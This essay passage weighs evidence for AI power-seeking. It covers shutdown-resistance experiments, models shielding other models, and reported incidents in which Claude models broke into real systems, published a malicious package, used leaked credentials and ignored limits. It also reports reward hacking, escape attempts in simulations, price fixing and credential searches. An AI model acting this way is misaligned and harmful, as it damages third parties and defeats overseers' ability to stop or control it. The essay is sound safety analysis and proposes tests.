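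Summerfield and colleagues' best suggestion is to compare shutdown with a harmless conflict. Suppose an experimenter tells a model to recommend dessert A, then tells it that dessert B is better. The model might waver between them, much as it might waver between finishing its math and shutting down, but nobody would call this a threat to humanity. If models override a late instruction about desserts as often as a late instruction to shut down, the shutdown experiments don't show any special attitude to survival.

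That would be a very useful control, but resistance to shutdown that comes from confusion can still harm people who need to stop the system. Google DeepMind's researchers similarly describe their findings as evidence of a risk of accidents.

A 2026 study from the University of California found that models acted to preserve other models, and did so more when they knew that other models were present in the scenario (Fortune, 2026). Instrumental convergence explains this behavior less easily, because a planner has a reason to protect another system only if it needs that system's help. The researchers suggested that models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. An experimenter could test whether planning explains the behavior by making the other model useless to the task, or even a hindrance. If a model still protects it,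 imitation is a better explanation than planning.

### Models that broke into real systems

All these experiments used artificial situations. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and find a secret piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

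The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. To publish the package, the model had needed an account, which required an email address. It first looked for money to pay for a phone number so that it could get one, and when that failed, it found a free email service.

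This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. The model's goal didn't include getting money or other companies' credentials, but it went after both because they would help. It also behaved like Arbital's traveler, who buys the cheaper plane ticket. Access and money were useful to it only as steps toward the secret text. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models pursued goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

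Other evidence does not fit well with the picture of a relentless planner. In the earliest incident, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. Another configuration error prevented this, and the model tried to give up seven more times. Anthropic also replayed an incident in which an internal research model had lost contact with its target, this time offering it a way to quit without penalty. The model quit within four turns in every trial. When Anthropic started the replay from a later point in the incident, while the model was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in 40% of trials. An agent that cared only about finding the secret text would have kept searching for another route.

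Mythos 5 also became less likely to respect a limit a few turns after being reminded of it. Anthropic replayed parts of its session and inserted a reminder to leave all other systems alone. The model stopped in 90% of trials when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". A planner that had accepted the limit would have no reason to drop it three turns later, so the effect looks more like a habit of continuing than a calculation about what would best serve a goal.

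The model's treatment of evidence may have a similar cause. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In the original session, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. Extra hints that the internet was real made it more likely to mention the possibility, but not much less likely to go ahead. It abandoned its original plan only when it received an explicit message that it was connected to a live system, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of trials.

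In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on operational failures, because the models' outputs expressed a belief that everything was simulated. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on those statements. The revision was legitimate because the new explanation came from replays and other tests that could have supported the old one.

A simpler explanation for some of the recklessness is that a model rewarded for cheating on badly designed training tasks may make a habit of pushing past obstacles. Anthropic suspects that such cheating, which it calls reward hacking, is the main reason some of its models try to leave a restricted environment more readily than others. In a simulation of another company's security incident, none of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack, but a model it had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

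Anthropic also reduced the biased reasoning by training a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks that rewarded it for respecting limits and accepting failure. This version averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. So training can substantially change how recklessly a model pursues the same sort of task. Instrumental convergence still explains why credentials and access are useful to an agent trying to get past an obstacle, but knowing that they are useful isn't enough to predict which models will break in to get them.

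Anthropic's simulated replications show the same variation. In one scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. In another, Mythos 5 tried to escape its restrictions in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 never did. A more capable model can therefore be less reckless than its predecessor. But these results are hard to apply to real situations, because in the first scenario the newer models did serious harm only after correctly concluding that their surroundings were fake.

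Earlier system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with its models, described milder examples. Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a business test after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials without permission. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of anything as serious as the Mythos 5 incident.

### One goal or many

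Some of Anthropic's own leaders doubt that such behavior confirms the usual argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei describes a version of that argument in which a model is trained on many different tasks, gaining power helps with many of them, and the model learns to seek power in general. This version is better than inferring that a model will seek power just because power is useful, since it describes a process that might produce the behavior.

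Amodei objects that people treat this argument as a proof when it depends on hidden assumptions. The most important is that a model will pursue a single, narrow goal and derive all its other behavior from it. He says real models are much more complicated. They inherit many humanlike motives and characters from their training text, and later training can teach them both what to achieve and how to do it.

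This is close to Thorstad's point about money, and it is a serious objection to predicting single-minded behavior from current training. But having several goals doesn't necessarily prevent it. As one critic of Amodei argued online, an agent may satisfy some of its goals cheaply and then spend nearly everything on the rest. Suppose an agent divides $R$ units of resources between two things it values, spending $x$ on the first and $y$ on the second, and tries to maximize

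$$U = 2\sqrt{x} + \ln y.$$

It does best when another unit would add the same value in either place, so $1/\sqrt{x}=1/y$, or $y=\sqrt{x}$. With 2 units, it puts one in each. With a million, it puts about 999,000 in the first and about 1,000 in the second. An agent that looks balanced could therefore come to look obsessive as it gains resources.

The example assumes that the agent adds up its values in this way and always wants more of the first thing. A model that has learned not to deceive people, and treats this as a limit on its actions, need not trade away honesty as its resources grow. So the calculation answers Amodei's objection only if training produces the kind of agent the example assumes, and he doubts that it does.

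Amodei still thinks that powerful AI may be dangerous. He expects models to develop many strange behaviors, some of which will persist, and some of the persistent ones may be destructive. For example, a model might imitate rebellious machines from science fiction, or decide that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. Eight months later, Anthropic described a model that had attacked real systems while insisting that they were simulated. This loosely resembles the video game example, but so many kinds of strange behavior are possible that a resemblance to one of them isn't surprising.

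### Are weak systems evidence?

Amodei's critics reply that current models are too weak to be good evidence of how powerful ones will behave. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a careful version of this reply in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026, with ASI short for artificial superintelligence). Byrnes argues that an AI system that could found and run innovative companies for years would need some way to find the right actions. It might imitate people who know what to do, or search for actions that would bring about a future that meets its goals.

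Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and that this is why they aren't ruthless. But he expects imitation to fail when a system has to go far beyond what people have already discovered. He thinks developers will then have to build systems that search for whatever works, and he expects those systems to be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it. On this view, the good behavior of current language models is no evidence either way about superintelligence.

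This reply has some merit, because the behavior of a system that imitates people wouldn't reveal much about one that searches for its own ways to reach a goal. But the reply depends on a sharp division between imitation and search that current training blurs. Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning, and models have solved mathematical problems that no person had solved. A commenter on Byrnes's essay also pointed out that people invent things by pursuing goals and usually aren't ruthless, so a system that began by imitating people might keep some human restraint as it improved. Byrnes replied that the influence of imitation would fade if such systems kept learning for long enough.

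If this reply is a reason to discount the good behavior of language models as evidence against the thesis, it is also a reason to discount their resistance to shutdown as evidence for it. Believers can't dismiss the controls because the models were weak and still count Palisade's first result as a success.

Another reply to Amodei is that a system which doesn't seek power will turn out not to be powerful enough to do what people want. That may be true, but it could make the thesis impossible to test. If someone decides that a system isn't powerful because it hasn't sought power, no well-behaved system can count against the thesis. This is like choosing a measure of fitness after seeing the wing. Byrnes largely avoids this problem, because founding and running a company for years is a test of ability that isn't defined by power-seeking. If several systems passed it and had good opportunities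 to take control but didn't, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's prediction.

If Byrnes is right, people would find out only by building systems that could disempower them. Predictions that could be proven wrong sooner would be much better.

### Predictions that could fail

Some tests would bear on whether current models reason instrumentally at all, and others on whether the tendency will grow:

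1. If a model resists shutdown because of its task, it should resist more when more work remains, and stop resisting when it learns that another system will finish the job. If neither change matters, the planning explanation is wrong for that model.
2. Models should avoid shutdown more than they avoid other late changes of plan that would cost the task just as little. If they treat a canceled dessert and a canceled session alike, they have no general tendency to preserve themselves. If both changes would ruin the task, however, a planner should resist both.
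3. Agents working on many unrelated tasks should collect spare credentials, money or computing power when these are cheap and might be useful later. If they consistently take only what the present task requires, that counts against Goal Pursuit in any form that would lead to large accumulations of power.
4. The commenter who disputed Google DeepMind's diagnosis expects instrumental reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. Developers could train otherwise identical models on short and long tasks, with the same instruction about limits. If the second group was no more inclined to gain or keep control over several generations of models, the argument would lose much of its support.
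5. An instruction to allow shutdown should leave other harmful ways of protecting a task untouched, if the same commenter is right. If a short general instruction to respect people's control also prevented behaviors that nobody had listed, in situations unlike those in training, power-seeking would be much easier to prevent than the commenter expects.

A failed prediction about current models would not settle what a superintelligence would do. But proponents of the argument would have to say which difference between the systems explains the failure, and predict when resistance to shutdown should appear. Skeptics who attribute resistance to unclear instructions should likewise expect it to stay rare as models improve, when instructions are clear.

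Researchers will also have to make the tests convincing to the models. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, a true prediction can look false. The opposite error can occur if a model behaves badly because it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic's incidents avoided the first problem only because a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet, and even then Mythos 5 kept calling it a simulation.
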